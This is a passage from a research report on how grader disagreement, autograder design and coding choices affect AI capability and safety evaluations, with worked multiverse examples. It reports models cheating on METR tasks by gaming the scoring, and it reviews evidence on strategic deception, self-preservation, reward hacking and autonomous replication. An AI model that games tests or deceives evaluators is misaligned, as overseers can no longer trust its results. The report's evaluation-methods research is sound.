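Even a high kappa is weak evidence that two graders would reach the same decision. Suppose the threshold is 50 passes, and two graders both pass 47 of 100 attempts, both fail another 47, and disagree on the other 6. Their kappa is 0.88 however those 6 are divided. If each grader passes 3 of them, both count 50 passes and the model reaches the threshold. If one grader passes all 6 and the other fails all 6, their totals are 53 and 47, and the model reaches the threshold only by the first grader's count.

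One-sided disagreement of this kind occurs in practice. *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' research ability, had a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model grade the same work against the same checklists. They gave the same verdict on 92.8% of 9,874 items, with a kappa of 0.72. But Qwen passed 648 items that DeepSeek failed, while DeepSeek passed only 67 that Qwen failed, so the overall pass rate was 82% under DeepSeek and 88% under Qwen. The ranking of the seven agents hardly changed, so either grader would do for identifying the best agent. But if a company set a pass mark of 85%, the choice of grader could decide whether an agent passed.

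Experts who give similar scores can also differ on the verdict. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, three specialists in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 records of how models defended against misuse and 50 harmful responses. The single-rater ICC for their scores was 0.91 for the first set and 0.85 for the second, while kappa for their verdicts was 0.71 and 0.68. The two statistics are on different scales, so the lower kappa values don't show that the experts agreed less on verdicts than on scores. But if the threshold is 60, two experts who score a response 59 and 61 will reach opposite verdicts even though their scores are nearly the same.

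Evaluators could therefore report agreement on the decision alongside agreement on the items. Each grader would code every item independently, and the evaluators would apply the aggregation rule to each grader's codes separately. A result such as "two of three graders placed the model above the threshold" is cruder than a kappa, since one model yields only one decision per grader, but it measures agreement on the decision the company has to make. Evaluators could get a finer figure by picking each item's code at random from one of the graders and repeating this thousands of times, but this would treat the disagreements as independent and so understate the effect of a disagreement of principle.

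Breaking down the item-level figures also helps. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorts items by how far human raters agree on them before comparing a language model with the raters. On summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo fell significantly short of the human standard of agreement, even on the items where people agreed most. An overall figure could not have shown that the shortfall extended beyond ambiguous items. For capability evaluations, the natural breakdown is by whether an item could plausibly change the decision.

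Readers also need to know who the graders were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires evaluators to state, at a minimum, human graders' qualifications and institutional affiliations. For full credit, evaluators must also report how many graders they used and how they recruited them.

### Experts grading the same answers

Experts can disagree even after training together on the same written scales. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models had given to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists rated eight factors, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm, on five-point scales with a written description of each point. They trained together for 90 minutes beforehand and did not know which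 model had written each answer. The single-rater ICC was poor on every factor, ranging from 0.087 to 0.295. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the highest ICC only to 0.556.

The graders disagreed more where the stakes were higher. Their ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points both on answers that might support suicidal thoughts and on those that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.57 on those that might support self-harm, and 0.46 on answers about ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD, about 0.14 points, is statistically significant but modest.

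More seriously, some psychiatrists consistently scored lower than others. One factor was whether an answer made the limits of an AI model clear. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on this factor, including 163 of the 170 that the most lenient psychiatrist rated 4. Interviews showed that the strict psychiatrist gave high marks only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues consider both positions clinically defensible.

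Some of the low figures may be partly an artefact of how little the ratings varied. Even the strictest psychiatrist's average rating was above 4.7 out of 5 on both harm factors, and the ICC can be low when ratings differ little between answers, much as kappa can be when nearly every item fails. This cannot explain the two-point gaps over the model's limits.

Adding more psychiatrists would make the average rating more reliable. By the standard formula, about nine raters like these would raise the overall ICC from 0.27 to 0.75, which is excellent by convention. But Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging incompatible standards produces a compromise that may match no psychiatrist's judgement. They also found that the psychiatrists disagreed most about the limits of an AI model when rating GPT-5's answers. Graders who agreed well on last year's model may therefore agree less on its successor.

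Agreement was much higher in a study of security risks. In *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), one rater assigned a severity band to each threat to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight independent raters from universities and industry then rated 25 of the threats, chosen to cover the range of bands and include some near the cutoff for "High". All eight rated the same five threats, and four raters rated each of the other 20. Their ratings matched the original band in 111 of 120 cases, and pairs of raters chose the same band 92% of the time.

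The same ratings produced a Gwet's AC2 of 0.984 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.802, with a 95% confidence interval for alpha of 0.52 to 0.98. Aviv and colleagues weighted both coefficients so that a one-band disagreement counted for little. This is reasonable for judging whether experts broadly agree on severity, but at a cutoff a one-band disagreement is enough to change the outcome. Exact agreement is more useful here, though it also covers all 25 threats rather than only those near the cutoff.

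The difference in method probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. The security raters filled in 21 narrower ratings for each threat, in a setting the study had fixed, and a formula calculated the band from those ratings. The psychiatrists had to judge broad qualities and decide for themselves what an isolated message implied about its sender.

Graders still disagree when the questions are narrow. *PRBench* (2025) tests professional reasoning with detailed rubrics written by experts. When two experts judged whether answers to 101 tasks met each criterion, their average kappa was only 0.589. Three language models graded the same answers. Two of them agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.603 and 0.605, and the third agreed less, at 0.535.

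### A fault to fix or a real difference of view

People who build safety benchmarks are divided over what low agreement means. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Some saw low agreement as a fault to fix. One of these considered reliability necessary for a valid benchmark, but not sufficient. Another, who worked on mental health, had used group discussions and several rounds of annotation to get expert annotators to agree. Others saw low agreement as a sign that people really hold different views of safety. One pointed out that stereotypes differ by region, and wanted benchmarks to cover the full range of perspectives instead of enforcing a single correct one.

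Which view is right depends on whether the graders disagree about facts or standards. If two graders disagree about whether a piece of attack code runs, one of them is wrong and more information should settle it. But if psychiatrists disagree about whether a chatbot must remind users that it is not a professional, they disagree about standards, and training them until they all give the same answer would hide the fact that someone chose which standard to apply.

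Grading dangerous capability evaluations often involves judgement as well as facts. Two biologists may agree on every fact about a flawed protocol and still code the flaw differently, because one has a trained technician in mind and the other a novice. A capability threshold should specify which of the two it applies to. If it doesn't, low agreement is a sign that the threshold is incomplete, and graders who meet to agree on a single code will fill the gap without anyone revising the policy.

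### How much autograders disagree

Companies already rely on autograders in capability evaluations. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes OpenAI biology tests in which a language model grades written answers, sometimes against detailed rubrics.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared three autograders designed to detect unsafe content. All three graded five models' responses to 346 harmful questions, with and without reference documents. LlamaGuard and WildGuard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.66. ShieldGemma agreed with them only moderately, at 0.47 and 0.48. Overall, the three still flagged similar shares of responses as unsafe, at 14% for LlamaGuard, 17% for ShieldGemma and 20% for WildGuard.

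The similarity disappears within the categories that matter to frontier safety frameworks. On cyberattacks, LlamaGuard flagged 24% of responses and WildGuard 22%, but ShieldGemma flagged only 4%. On chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged 33%, about twice as many as LlamaGuard. An evaluator who used only ShieldGemma would have judged the models much safer on cyberattacks, and more dangerous on chemical weapons, than one who used either of the other autograders. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm rather than mistakes. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, which would explain why it flagged almost no responses about fraud.

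Agreement between autograders depends heavily on the coding task. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted 572,645 outputs into five categories by whether each output contained explicit reasoning, and gave the same label to 96.9% of them. Agreement was lower in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, where three language models graded 200 samples on several measures. Only factual correctness in answers to questions reached an acceptable alpha, at 0.68. Alpha for factual correctness in summaries was 0.55. A reliability figure from one task is therefore weak evidence about another, even with the same graders and criterion.

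The design of the autograder matters as well as the model behind it. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five designs on four sets of answers that experts had already graded. Two sets concerned biology. One contained 48 written answers about engineering bacteria, and the other contained records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier. The remaining two sets were school essays and responses to harmful requests.

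The simplest design gives the model the experts' rubric in a single prompt. In the second, called metaprompting, a language model first rewrites the rubric in more detail. In the third, software searches for the prompt that works best on artificial examples. The other two split the rubric into parts that the model grades separately. Dev and colleagues used a weighted tree of criteria for the essays and harmful requests, and a checklist for the two biology sets. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' grade, as a percentage of the grading scale.

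| Answers | Single rubric | Criteria graded separately | Rubric rewritten by a model | Prompt found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13% | 14% | 13% | 20% |
| Responses to harmful requests | 10% | 24% | 44% | 47% |
| Written biology answers | 12% | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| DNA-ordering records | 4% | 9% | 13% | 19% |

The single rubric was best or nearly tied for best on all four sets. On harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3, the same model grading the same responses was off by an average of 0.3 points with the single rubric and 1.4 points with the prompt found by search. Dev and colleagues suggest that the search had tailored the prompt too closely to the artificial examples. But Claude 3.5 Haiku did better with the checklist on the written biology answers, where its error was 16%, compared with 26% with the single rubric. All the models in the study are now old, and newer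 ones may be less sensitive to the grading design.

The limited evidence comparing GPT-4.1 with human graders is encouraging. On the written biology answers, three people with no more than introductory college biology had an average error of 19%, compared with 12% for GPT-4.1, but this advantage was not statistically significant after adjusting for differences between individual graders. Only one expert graded each DNA-ordering record, so it is also unclear how closely experts would have agreed with each other on those.

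These average errors also don't show whether an autograder consistently scored too generously or made errors in both directions, which matters a great deal when the result is used in a threshold decision.

### Changing the grader or the wording

The clearest evidence that a grader can change a result comes from experiments that hold the answers fixed. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports such an experiment, using a common test of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Researchers add a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

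Young coded 10,276 such cases from 12 models in three ways. A search for set phrases, such as a reference to what "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. When a panel of three language models also checked the cases the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had actually served as a reason for the answer, the figure was 69.7%.

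The gap was widest for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. The search and panel together found an acknowledgement in 97% of these cases and Sonnet in 54%, with a kappa of 0.06. Of the 885 cases where the two methods disagreed, 883 were ones that the search and panel counted and Sonnet rejected. The methods applied different standards for whether a model must present the hint as the reason for its answer or only mention it. Both standards are defensible, but the choice between them changes the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the search and panel but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

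Changing the grader often affects rankings less than individual grades. Rankings held up in *ARE-bench*, and in *WHBench* the two graders ranked the models very similarly (a correlation of 0.92) although they gave the same overall label to only 52% of responses. But a ranking is safe only if the new grader treats all models roughly alike. Sonnet was stricter than the search and panel on ten of Young's models and more generous on the other two. Changing the grader changed scores in these experiments, and in Young's it also changed which model was judged most faithful. None of the experiments involved a company's formal determination.

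Rewording the instructions can also change the scores, even with the same grader. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on a rating scale but kept the description of each level, so that the best level might become a 1 instead of a 5. A grader that follows the descriptions should choose the same level as before. The study compared the effect with the small differences that appear when the same model grades the same answers twice. Across 35 combinations of grader and benchmark, reversing the scale never improved consistency, and no grader was entirely unaffected.

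*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) made gentler changes, reordering or paraphrasing the criteria. GPT-4o-mini's scores shifted most under methods that use the raw rubric directly, and less when the method first converted the rubric into a fixed specification and then adjusted the distribution of scores. This stability is useful, but it shows only that the wording has less influence, not that the specification is correct.

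Running an autograder several times does not reveal this problem, because repeated runs with one prompt measure only the randomness in the model's output (*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, 2026). An evaluation normally uses a single phrasing of the instructions, and any bias from that phrasing affects every run. To measure that bias, evaluators have to paraphrase the instructions while keeping the answers and checklist fixed. Three paraphrases are too few for a precise estimate.

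### Reliable graders can be wrong

Every statistic in the first table measures whether graders agree, but graders can agree on the wrong answer. For example, a search for fixed phrases gives identical results every time but misses any acknowledgement worded differently.

Language models may be especially prone to agreeing for the wrong reasons, since they learn from overlapping data. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared how seven raters, some human and some AI, labelled the outcomes of proposed astronomy questions. Kappa was only 0.17 between the human raters but 0.60 between two leading models from different companies, which gave the same label to 67 of 90 questions. If the researchers had checked only the models against each other, as many evaluators do to save money, they would have concluded that the labels were moderately reliable. The study recommends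 redesigning the categories and measuring agreement between people before scoring any grader against them.

A grader's verdicts can also be stable because it doesn't follow the rubric closely enough, so consistency across repeated runs doesn't show that it is applying the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the grading criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations and left the answers unchanged. A grader that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdict every time, but this one did so in only 17% of cases for answers by one model and 32% for answers by another. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been imperfect despite the researchers' manual check, but that is unlikely to explain so many failures.

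Shared errors are particularly dangerous in threshold decisions because comparing the graders' decisions doesn't reveal them either. Two graders who are lenient in the same way will have a high kappa and put the model on the same side of the threshold. Adding a third grader with the same fault makes the result look more secure. The errors may also be largest in the cases that matter most. In *FUSE*, the autograder understated the danger of models' behaviour most in the records that the experts considered least safe.

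Agreement between graders doesn't show whether they are lenient or strict, so evaluators need some items whose correct grade they know independently. In cybersecurity, they can often find out whether an attack works by running it. Carrying out a dangerous laboratory plan would defeat the purpose of the evaluation, so evaluators can instead give graders sound plans for harmless experiments, along with copies in which an expert has planted a fatal error. How often a grader catches the errors and how often they reject a working plan show whether they are lenient or strict.

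## Repeating an evaluation under every defensible coding

When graders disagree about standards, more checking will not produce a single correct code for the disputed items. Evaluators can still find out whether the dispute changes the conclusion by computing the result under each set of codes that a competent grader could defend. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis.

### How the method works

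Before analysing raw data, researchers usually have to group answers into categories, combine variables and decide whom to exclude. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, describes such choices as often defensible but rarely grounded in strong theory.

*Increasing Transparency* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced the method by reanalysing two studies of the menstrual cycle. The original researchers had reported that women's religious and political attitudes varied with their fertility, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. They had to decide who was single, but one of the questionnaire's four possible answers on relationship status, "dating or involved with only one partner", could describe either group.

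Steegen and colleagues listed five choices of this kind, taking the options from earlier papers by the same research group where they could. There were five ways to divide the cycle into days of high and low fertility, and two ways (three in the second study) to estimate when the next period would start. The ambiguous answer could count as single, count as in a relationship, or lead to exclusion. There were three rules for irregular cycles and two for women who were unsure of their dates. For the first study this made 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty were inconsistent, because they used one estimate of cycle length to exclude women and another to date the next period. Removing inconsistent combinations left 120 in the first study and 210 in the second. They ran the original analysis on every one.

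The first study had reported a significant effect on religiosity (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave one. In the second study, 42% of combinations gave a significant effect on religiosity and 49% gave one on social attitudes. The 210 results for social attitudes depended largely on how the researchers coded one ambiguous answer to one question. The effect was nearly always significant if they counted the answer as single, and not significant if they counted it as in a relationship.

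A clearer question would have removed that choice and cut the two sets of combinations to 40 and 70, which Steegen and colleagues call deflating the multiverse. Recording the coding in advance would not have had the same effect, because readers would still have seen only one combination.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, developed a closely related method. They first identify the specifications (complete combinations of choices) that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not duplicates of one another. They then plot the results, usually from smallest to largest, above a chart that marks the choices behind each one, so readers can see which options cluster at either end. Finally, they test all the specifications jointly. One way is to repeatedly shuffle the data to remove any real effect, redraw the curve each time, and count how often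 chance alone produces a curve as extreme as the real one. They applied the method to three published findings and found that one was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

### Adapting it to a capability threshold

For a capability threshold, the main question is whether the result reaches the line. Evaluators could proceed in five steps.

1. List the disputed items with their defensible codes, the defensible rules for excluding runs, and the defensible readings of the line.
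2. Remove combinations that contradict themselves or duplicate others.
3. Compute the result for each remaining combination.
4. Report how many combinations reach the line, along with the lowest and highest results.
5. Find the choice that best separates the combinations above the line from those below it.

The joint test has no obvious counterpart here, because the evaluators are not testing whether an effect exists. Each combination would still need its own confidence interval, because the method does not account for sampling noise.

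Under a hypothetical policy, a model reaches the threshold if it does as well as a skilled professional on a set of 24 tasks. Graders agree that the model passed 10 tasks and failed 7, but they disagree about 3. The remaining 4 runs ended when the test environment crashed, possibly because of something the model did. Evaluators could count these runs as failures, exclude them, or replace them with reruns, of which the model passed 2. Professionals passed 50% of the tasks in one working day and 60% with no time limit, and the policy does not specify which figure to use as the threshold.

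Each of the three disputed items can be coded in two ways, which gives eight codings. With three treatments of the crashed runs and two readings of the threshold, there are 48 combinations. The table shows under how many of the eight codings the model reaches the threshold.

| Treatment of the crashed runs | Line at 50% | Line at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Count as fails | 4 | 0 |
| Exclude | 8 | 4 |
| Replace with reruns | 8 | 1 |
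| Total | 20 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The score ranges from 42% to 65%, and the model reaches the line in 25 of the 48 combinations (52%). The reading of the line affects the outcome most. Someone who knew only that choice could correctly guess whether the model reaches the line in 39 of the 48 combinations, compared with 33 for someone who knew only how the crashed runs were treated and 29 for someone who knew only the code of one disputed item. The company would therefore gain more from clarifying its policy than from another round of grading.

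Whether an item is pivotal also depends on the other choices. If evaluators exclude the crashed runs and set the threshold at 50%, the model reaches it even if it fails all three disputed items. If they set it at 60% instead, six of the eight codings contain an item whose recoding alone would change the result. Of all 48 combinations, 16 contain such an item.

The number of codings doubles with each disputed item, so 20 items give more than a million. Computing the results takes little work because nobody has to regrade anything, but so many results are hard to interpret. Evaluators can reduce the number by grouping items that depend on the same question. If the three disputed items all depend on whether the model was allowed to use a certain file, they pass or fail together. This leaves 12 combinations, 7 of which reach the threshold.

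### A specification curve for safety benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is a pre-registered study that applied a specification curve to AI safety tests. Six models answered questions directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work. ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools. Multi-agent adds a critic that reviews the answer. Map-reduce breaks the question into parts, sends them to the model separately and combines the answers. Across 60,112 scored responses, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points compared with direct questioning. The other two each lowered it by 0.8 points.

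Gringras's primary curve covered 18 combinations of three choices: which benchmarks to include (three options), which models to include (three options), and whether unreadable answers counted as unsafe or were dropped. The harm from map-reduce was statistically significant in all 18, with the odds of a safe answer 27% to 49% lower than under direct questioning. The smaller multi-agent and ReAct effects were significant in only 15 and 12 combinations, respectively.

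A broader, exploratory curve varied nine choices and had 384 combinations. Map-reduce appeared in 256 of them and did significant harm in 233. The multi-agent scaffold, however, significantly improved safety in 74% of specifications, whereas the main analysis suggested that adding a critic made models slightly less safe. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within 2 points as negligible, and the main estimate was 0.8. It is therefore safer to conclude that the scaffold had little or no effect overall than that it improved or reduced safety.

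Deciding how to count unreadable answers is much like deciding how to count crashed runs in the invented example. The choice made little difference to most results, but on multiple-choice questions ReAct lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe and raised it by 0.6 points if they were excluded.

The curves were also smaller than planned, as Gringras had listed 29 analytic choices and intended to run 1,000 to 2,000 specifications. The primary curve did not vary the grader, although the choice of grader had a large effect elsewhere in the study. On the one benchmark that needed a judge, Gringras compared two graders, a language model and a search for words that signal a refusal. The word search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. One of these was a fall of 14.2 points under the word search but a rise of 3.6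 points under the language model. The map-reduce result is less exposed to this problem, because 81% of the responses were multiple-choice answers that needed no judge. Still, a curve can look stable because the analyst has held an influential choice fixed.

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) treats the grader as one of the choices to vary. Its reanalysis of a published social science study covers 960 combinations of choices, and the options for coding the texts include an older machine-learning method, smaller language models trained for the task, and large language models. Evaluators could vary the autograder in the same way.

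### Rescoring the evidence on loss of control

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) varied human judgements directly. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three raters judged whether each study really measured the property, how fully the study covered it, and whether the findings would hold outside the laboratory. On each question, a rater could find the study reasonable, call for caution or find it insufficient, and the majority view became the score.

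Fixed rules then turned the scores into a label for each study and each property, from "highly implausible" to "highly plausible". The label "speculative" meant that the evidence was too weak or contradictory. One score of "insufficient" was enough to make a whole study "speculative".

The raters were unanimous on 60% of the 75 scores. Fleiss's kappa was only 0.24 and Gwet's coefficient was 0.67. They differed largely because the raters called for caution in most of their ratings. Uuk and colleagues then considered what a stricter rater and a more generous one would have concluded.

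| Property | Stricter rater | Actual result | More generous rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency (acting and planning autonomously) | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning an unintended goal in training) | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
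| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training reward) | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |

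No property has the same label in all three columns, but only situational awareness changes direction. The review concluded overall that loss of control is "weakly plausible". Strategic deception is the only property that still has that label under stricter rating.

These scenarios make every judgement stricter or more generous together, so they can miss the effect of a single item. Uuk and colleagues published each rater's scores, so readers can check this. On autonomous replication, one study supported the property and another opposed it, and because they cancelled out, the label was "speculative". One of the three raters considered the coverage of both studies insufficient. If a second rater had agreed about only the supporting study, the veto would have removed that study and the label would have become "weakly implausible", whereas agreement about only the opposing study would have made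 it "weakly plausible".

One rater's vote on one item could therefore have moved this conclusion in either direction. A stricter vote could even have made the risk look more plausible by disqualifying the study that found evidence against it. Uuk and colleagues did not vary their aggregation rules, and these votes would have mattered less without the veto. No company's formal determination rested on the review, so a different vote could have changed only the interpretation of published research.

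### Human and AI analysts

A multiverse contains only the alternatives that its author thinks of. In a many-analyst study, several people or teams get the same data and question, and each chooses its own method. In a crowd reanalysis of 100 social science studies, 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion. That supports most of the original findings, but about a quarter of the reanalyses did not reach the same conclusion.

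Analysts may reach different results because they are answering slightly different questions. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman) describes a dispute over an earlier many-analyst project. Critics found that the results varied much less after keeping only the analyses that plausibly estimated the same quantity. Graders in a capability evaluation would create the same problem if they had different users in mind.

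AI agents make such exercises much cheaper. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that fully autonomous AI analysts reproduce the spread of results found in human many-analyst studies at a fraction of the cost. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) applies an AI-run multiverse analysis to ten papers and identifies the three choices that most often overturn each paper's published result. This is close to the fifth step for a capability threshold.

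However, the agents' conclusions can depend on their instructions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, mild framing shifted the conclusions only modestly, but explicit or repeated encouragement could shift them substantially. The study therefore recommends publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that AI-built multiverses could also make p-hacking easier, since a researcher could generate many results and report only the preferred ones. A company that used agents to recode its own evaluation would face the same temptation. To reduce the risk, it could ask one group of agents for the strongest defensible case that the model reached the threshold and another for the strongest defensible case that it did not, then publish both.

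### Why the share above the line is not a probability

In the invented example, the model reaches the line in 52% of combinations. This share depends on how the analyst wrote the list, so it should not be mistaken for a 52% chance that the model has the capability. If the analyst divides "count as fails" into two slightly different rules that give the same scores, there are 64 combinations and the share falls to 45%, although the analyst has learned nothing new about the model. If the analyst later learns from server logs that the company's own equipment caused the crashes, counting those runs as fails is no longer defensible. Removing that option from the original list raises the share to 66%.

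Rohrer and colleagues call this mistake the "illusion of probability". Readers tend to assume that the most frequent result is the most likely, but some combinations may be more plausible than others, and many are nearly identical. The alternative is a "possibilistic" reading, in which any result produced by a justified combination is possible, however rare it is.

This reading suits a company that wants to rule out a dangerous capability. If the company claims that a model is below the line under every defensible coding, a single justified exception refutes the claim. In the example, the company could not make that claim under either reading of the line.

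The possibilistic reading is less suitable for deciding when to impose burdensome safeguards. With enough disputed items, some combination of codes will nearly always reach the threshold, even if a grader would have to resolve every doubt in the same direction to get there. The earlier comparison of a missed danger with a false alarm requires a probability that the model has the capability, which a multiverse does not provide. To estimate it, evaluators would have to judge how plausible each combination is, perhaps starting from how often independent graders choose each code.

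### Which alternatives belong in the analysis

Weak alternatives can also outnumber sound ones. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) consider five choices with two options each, one better justified than the other. Only 1 of the 32 combinations, or 3%, uses the better option for every choice. With three options per choice, the figure is 0.4%. An average over all the combinations would then mostly describe poor analyses.

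Del Giudice and Gangestad give the example of a large study of teenagers' well-being and digital technology use. The researchers measured well-being with full questionnaires, but also with single questions and small groups of questions taken from them. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that the reliability of one full questionnaire was about 0.80, while that of its single questions was only about 0.14. The multiverse included more than 15,000 of these shortened measures. The researchers concluded that the link between technology and well-being was small. Rohrer and colleagues recount that another team drew its own specification curve from the same data and found a substantial negative link between social media use and well-being among girls. Both teams had examined a great many specifications but disagreed about which ones to include.

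Del Giudice and Gangestad propose examining each choice before running the analysis. If there is good reason to think the options are equivalent, the choice is Type E and all of them belong in the multiverse. If one option is better, the choice is Type N and the worse ones should be left out. If nobody can tell, the choice is Type U, and the analyst should explore the options without treating the spread of results as conclusive.

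They describe three ways options can fail to be equivalent. In measurement nonequivalence, one option measures the intended quantity less well. For example, a word search may miss many refusals that a careful expert would catch. In precision nonequivalence, one option gives a noisier estimate, as when evaluators exclude so many runs that few remain. In effect nonequivalence, the options answer different questions.

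The two readings of the line in the invented example have this last problem. One compares the model with professionals who have one day, and the other compares it with professionals who have unlimited time, which is a different question. By Del Giudice and Gangestad's standard, the 48 combinations should be split into two sets of 24. The model reaches the line in 83% of the first set and 21% of the second, and the pooled figure of 52% is not an answer to either question. How to treat the crashed runs is a Type U choice until someone reads the logs, which may turn it into Type N. How to grade the disputed items is a Type E choice only if the policy leaves the grading standard open. If the policy specifies that the user is a novice, it is wrong to grade a plan as though a trained technician would carry it out.

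Rohrer and colleagues find these distinctions sensible but doubt that they will settle many disputes. Researchers need to know the subject well to apply them, and Type U choices may be common. Without a record made in advance, researchers may also decide that options are equivalent when that supports their result. This worry is greater when a company grades its own model. Steegen and colleagues had already accepted that the method is subjective, but they thought it more misleading to present one combination as if it were the only one. Gelman, who worked on both papers, originally saw the method mainly as a tool for criticism, and that may be its best use here. It can show that a result depends on a doubtful choice, but a stable result is only as convincing as the list of alternatives.

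Even a complete list of codings leaves out decisions evaluators made before collecting the data, such as the format of the questions. Gringras put the same questions to models in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, models avoided doing so in 34% of multiple-choice answers and 53% of open-ended ones. GPT-5.2 scored highest in the first format and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the gap may not come entirely from the models' behaviour, but recoding the multiple-choice answers could not have revealed it.

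### Applying the method to a formal determination

No frontier AI company appears to have published a multiverse analysis of a formal determination. The three published scorings of GPT-5.6 Sol, which treat possible cheating differently, are a small-scale version of one, but they concern a score rather than a determination.

When a determination rests on a group's overall judgement, as OpenAI's finding on Astra did, the company has no rule to reapply to each result. Before the group decides, the company could instead show it the lowest and highest results that defensible codings produce, and ask whether it would reach the same conclusion under both. If it would not, the company would know that its determination depended on the grading.

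Outsiders could do much of the remaining work if companies published a table listing, for each item, an anonymous label, each grader's code and the reason for any exclusion. The table wouldn't need to include dangerous details. Uuk and colleagues' table of ratings was enough to find the single votes that could have changed their conclusion on autonomous replication.

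## Runs that may be cheating

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, before release in June 2026 and scored it in three ways. The scores differ only in how METR counted the runs in which it found that the model had cheated, yet they range from about 11 hours to more than 270. Knowing what the hours measure and how METR calculates them helps explain why the gap is so large.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

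A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so an 11-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work unattended for 11 hours.

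METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, and a task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate of their length.

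The model attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and software marks each run as a pass or a fail. Staff, language models and keyword searches then flag runs that may have gamed the scoring, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Several human reviewers check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the results.

METR fits a logistic curve to the final codes. If t is the length of a task, the model's chance of passing it is

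p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit picks the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks. With h at 12 hours and β at 1, the model would pass 80% of three-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and a third of 24-hour tasks.

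METR's time-horizon estimates are least reliable for long tasks. No task in the current suite takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The original suite also had this problem, and shash42 (2025) pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that it had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours.

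An invented suite shows how much a long task can matter. It has 20 four-hour tasks and 5 sixteen-hour tasks, and a model attempts each one six times. The model passes every run of 16 four-hour tasks and 2 sixteen-hour tasks, and fails every run of the rest. Because there are only two task lengths, the curve goes exactly through both pass rates, 80% at four hours and 40% at sixteen.

| Fails recoded as passes | Estimated time horizon |
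|---|---|
| None | 11.7 hours |
| One run of one sixteen-hour task | 12.8 hours |
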